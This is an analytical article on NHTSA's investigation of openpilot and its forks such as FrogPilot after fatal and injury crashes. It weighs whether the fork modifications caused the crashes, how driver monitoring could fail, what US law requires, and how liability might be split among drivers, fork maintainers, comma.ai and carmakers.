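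| Louisiana, February 2026 | 2022 Toyota RAV4 | Empty police car | Two dead | Reportedly FrogPilot |
| Missouri, September 2025 | 2020 Honda Accord | Vehicle ahead | Serious injury | Unclear |
| Utah, July 2026 | 2021 Toyota Corolla | Stopped saloon | Unclear | openpilot, version unclear |
| Other fatal crash | Unclear | Slow or stopped vehicle | Probably one dead | Unclear |

The last row is partly a deduction. Lambert found four of NHTSA's five crash reports in the agency's public data, and only the Louisiana report involved a death, so the second fatal crash is probably the one whose report Lambert didn't find. If two of the three victims died in Louisiana, the second crash killed one person. The table leaves out the remaining crash, which 汽车商业评论 doesn't describe.

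### Did the fork cause the Louisiana crash?

The Toyota was running a fork, but the fork's changes didn't necessarily cause the crash, because stock openpilot has the same weakness. comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the same lane can affect openpilot's adaptive cruise control, and says openpilot is designed to limit how hard it brakes.

If comma.ai's 2018 braking cap of 3.5 m/s² still applies, the formula for stopping distance, v²/2a, gives about 90 metres from 56 mph and about 190 metres from 82 mph. A driver who brakes hard on a dry road, at perhaps 8 m/s², needs less than half that distance. At motorway speeds, an alert driver could therefore stop for some obstacles that openpilot could not, even if it detected them perfectly. A fork could raise the limit, but a false alarm would then make the car brake violently in front of the traffic behind.

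Carmakers' own systems have failed in the same way. In early 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Automotive Dive reports that both cars were travelling at over 70 mph at night and that neither the driver nor BlueCruise braked before the impact. As far as the accounts show, nobody had modified the software. A similar crash in a car running a fork would therefore not be enough to show that the modifications caused it.

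We also can't learn much from these numbers about whether forks are more dangerous than unmodified openpilot. At least one of the five crashes seems to have involved a fork. If forks accounted for a fifth of the miles driven with comma devices, we would expect about one crash in five to involve a fork even if forks were no more dangerous. If they accounted for a twentieth, one in five would be more than expected, but a single crash would still be very weak evidence.

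FrogPilot could still have contributed. Its automatic switching between standard and experimental mode might have selected the mode that handles stopped cars worse. Or the driver might have been using always-on steering with cruise control off. The car would then have kept to its lane, towards the police car, with only the driver to brake. A driver used to the system controlling the speed might have realised this too late. These are possibilities for investigators to check, and either could have happened even if nobody had weakened the driver monitoring.

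### What the logs could settle

A complete log from the device could answer most of this. Investigators would need to know the exact software version and settings, and whether the system was controlling the steering, the speed or both. They would also need to know when the software detected the police car, if it ever did, whether it requested braking, and whether the panda let the command through. The CAN bus traffic should also show what the driver did with the pedals and the wheel.

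Investigators could also run stock openpilot on the recorded road video. If it missed the police car too, FrogPilot's changes would be a less likely cause. If it recognised the car in time, investigators could look for the change that explains the difference. But if stock openpilot would have braked, the car's position would have changed, and the rest of the recording wouldn't show what the cameras would have seen. The comparison can therefore identify the first difference in behaviour but can't prove that the car would have stopped.

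Because the code is open, anyone can compare FrogPilot with stock openpilot line by line, which outsiders can't do with Tesla's or Ford's software. The comparison only helps if someone knows which version was running, and comma.ai's phrase "appears to have been" suggests that the company wasn't sure. If the owner had switched off uploads, the only log may have been on the device that was in the fatal crash.

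In some cars, openpilot may have been steering while the factory cruise control kept the distance to the vehicle in front. Castillo mentions early reports from Rivian owners that openpilot relied on the car's own radar to keep that distance, though he hadn't verified them. In such a car, the carmaker might be responsible for the failure to brake.

The crash reports don't prove that openpilot was in use at the moment of impact. NHTSA explained in a 2022 summary of its reporting order that a company had to report a serious crash if the Level 2 system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it. If a driver had switched openpilot off 20 seconds before a serious crash, the company would still have had to report it.

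The reports can also miss crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators got in touch. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites these findings as a reason to tighten the order. Ford was collecting data from its cars but had not designed that system to send crash data. comma.ai is a much smaller company and lets owners turn off uploads, so it could easily miss crashes too, and the count of five may be too low.

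### The sleeping driver and the "hands free" slogan

The Missouri crash could be more informative about comma.ai's rules than the Louisiana one. The Honda was reportedly going 82 mph at impact, with the cruise control set to 80, which suggests that nothing had slowed the car after the driver fell asleep. Driver monitoring either wasn't running, didn't detect that the driver was asleep, or gave warnings that didn't wake the driver in time.

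Who is at fault depends largely on which version of the software the Honda was running. If it was stock openpilot, comma.ai's own safeguard failed. If it was a fork in which someone had weakened the monitoring, the crash would be a strong argument for the rule against doing so. It is also possible that openpilot was only steering. 汽车商业评论 points out that openpilot can slow the car for an unresponsive driver only if it controls the speed. Otherwise, it can sound an alarm or stop steering, and to stop steering at 80 mph is itself dangerous.

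NHTSA is looking at these protections as well as at openpilot's ability to detect stopped cars. Carscoops quotes the agency's plan to examine the "safeguards that are intended to ensure safe operation". This probably explains why NHTSA dwells on comma.ai's advertising in its opening document, citing the slogan "hands free driving for the car you already have", the 15-minute installation and the claim that openpilot can drive for hours without intervention. comma.ai's small print requires the driver to stay alert and ready to take over.

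The slogan and the small print don't strictly contradict each other, since a driver can take both hands off the wheel and still watch the road. But drivers who go hours without intervening learn to stop watching. 汽车商业评论 adds that driver monitoring may make some drivers complacent, because they expect a warning if their attention slips. This kind of advertising weakens comma.ai's position if it wants to blame a crash entirely on an inattentive driver, but it has no bearing on whether a fork's code was sound.

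Hotz stepped back from comma.ai's daily business in 2022. Neither he nor the company had answered TechCrunch's questions by 27 September, when IT之家 summarised TechCrunch's report. NHTSA doesn't seem to have moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis. Its list of the ten newest cases, opened between 23 October and 19 November, includes none about comma.ai.

### What US law asks of owners, businesses and developers

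US law puts most of the responsibility on the driver. In an article on Tesla crashes, Fortune (2022) quoted NHTSA as saying that "all state laws hold the human driver responsible" for operating the vehicle. A court can still find that a manufacturer shares the blame, but the driver can't escape responsibility just by blaming the software.

Federal law restricts businesses much more than it restricts owners. Under section 30122 of title 49 of the US Code, manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses may not knowingly disable equipment installed in a car to meet a federal safety standard. The section does not cover private owners, so an owner could disconnect a required airbag at home without violating it, although state law might forbid driving the car afterwards.

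The section also does little to stop a fork from removing comma.ai's driver monitoring, the most dangerous change a fork can make. No federal safety standard requires a camera that watches the driver of a Level 2 system. Even a garage that installed a fork without driver monitoring would probably not violate the ban, unless its work also disabled something that a standard does require.

Manufacturers of vehicle equipment have a separate duty to recall and remedy safety defects. comma.ai sells a device that controls cars, so describing openpilot as research software and "not a product" is unlikely to exempt the company from NHTSA's authority. The agency named both the devices and the software in its investigation. It's far less clear whether a volunteer who publishes a fork for free counts as a manufacturer. A company that sells devices with a fork already installed, such as the clones without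 a driver-facing camera, would find it much harder to argue that it isn't one.

### The argument over the Tesla video

Mike LaBarbera posted the video of his Tesla driving with sunnypilot a few days after the investigation began. The writer Cairo Smith objected that "You do not get mods on the freeway." Landymore quotes other critics who imagined themselves or their families dying because a stranger had chosen a free program with 2,000 or 3,000 GitHub stars over Tesla's own system. One imagined that the fatal change would be "vibe coded", meaning written by an AI model and not properly checked.

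The number of stars measures popularity, not how well a car brakes. Buying "the actually good system", as one critic recommended, doesn't remove the danger the critics had in mind, because Tesla's system also needs an attentive driver. NHTSA has investigated Tesla over similar crashes. Fortune's article describes a 2019 crash in Florida in which neither Autopilot nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died.

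Their worry about AI-written code is better founded. Someone with little experience can now use AI to change openpilot without understanding the change, and the modified software may work well on every ordinary drive.

LaBarbera's side starts from ownership, arguing that car owners already repair their own brakes, where a mistake can also kill a stranger. Forks can keep a device working after comma.ai stops supporting it, and they let outsiders find and fix faults without waiting for a company. If the driver is legally responsible for what the car does, it seems fair for the driver to choose the software too.

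The comparison with brakes is good but limited. Someone who replaces brake pads is usually trying to restore the car to its original design, and a mistake affects one car. A fork's maintainer can change how thousands of cars behave with one update, and the people who install it may not know that anything important has changed.

Legal responsibility doesn't fully answer the objection either, because it decides who pays or goes to prison only after a crash, when it can do little for the people killed. In the BlueCruise crashes, the drivers of all three stationary cars died, while both Ford drivers escaped with minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The people who died had not chosen to use BlueCruise. In Louisiana, the victims were passengers, who may have known about the comma device but could hardly have judged its code.

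All driving puts strangers at risk, including driving with stock openpilot or no assistance, so that risk alone can't justify a ban. It is a reason to hold someone who removes a protection to a stricter standard than someone who changes the colour of the screen. Owners can have a smoother ride without making the car less safe for others. The case for personal freedom is weakest when an owner turns off driver monitoring, because the owner gains some convenience while much of the added danger falls on people who get nothing in return.

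Nobody certifies a fork, as critics also complain, but no government body approves stock openpilot before release either. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which don't cover lane centering or driver monitoring. The more important difference is that a carmaker or comma.ai has an address, staff and money, so NHTSA can demand documents from it and victims can sue it, while some fork maintainers are known only by a username. Landymore makes a similar point about accountability.

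### Dividing the responsibility

It makes sense to hold people responsible for what they controlled. The driver chose the software and had to watch the road. A fork's maintainers should answer for what they changed, especially if they weakened driver monitoring or the safety code without clearly telling users. 汽车商业评论 notes that comma.ai may be responsible if the fault lies in a driving model or safety module that the fork kept unchanged. If the factory cruise control was managing the speed, the carmaker may also have to answer.

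A police officer standing beside the road never accepted the MIT licence, so its refusal of any warranty to people who use the code doesn't settle these questions. But holding volunteers liable for every crash that happens while their code is running would drive away careful developers along with reckless ones. A maintainer who keeps comma.ai's tests, documents the changes and leaves driver monitoring intact deserves much more protection from liability than someone who sells a device with the monitoring removed.

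None of this works unless investigators can find out what software was running. The device could keep a protected record of the software version, the settings and the last minute before a crash. Nobody would have to upload anything, so owners could keep their privacy. A developer determined to hide a change might tamper with the record, but most maintainers have no reason to, and honest ones would benefit because they could use it to show that their changes did not cause the crash.

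A recall would have the same difficulty reaching forks. After crashes involving emergency vehicles, Tesla sent its cars an online update to improve how Autopilot detects emergency lights in the dark. comma.ai can update stock openpilot in much the same way, but it can't update a fork. If NHTSA found a defect in code that both share, owners of the fork would have to wait for its developer to adopt the fix or reinstall stock openpilot themselves. If nobody maintained the fork any more, they could only reinstall stock openpilot, and only if comma.ai still supported their device.
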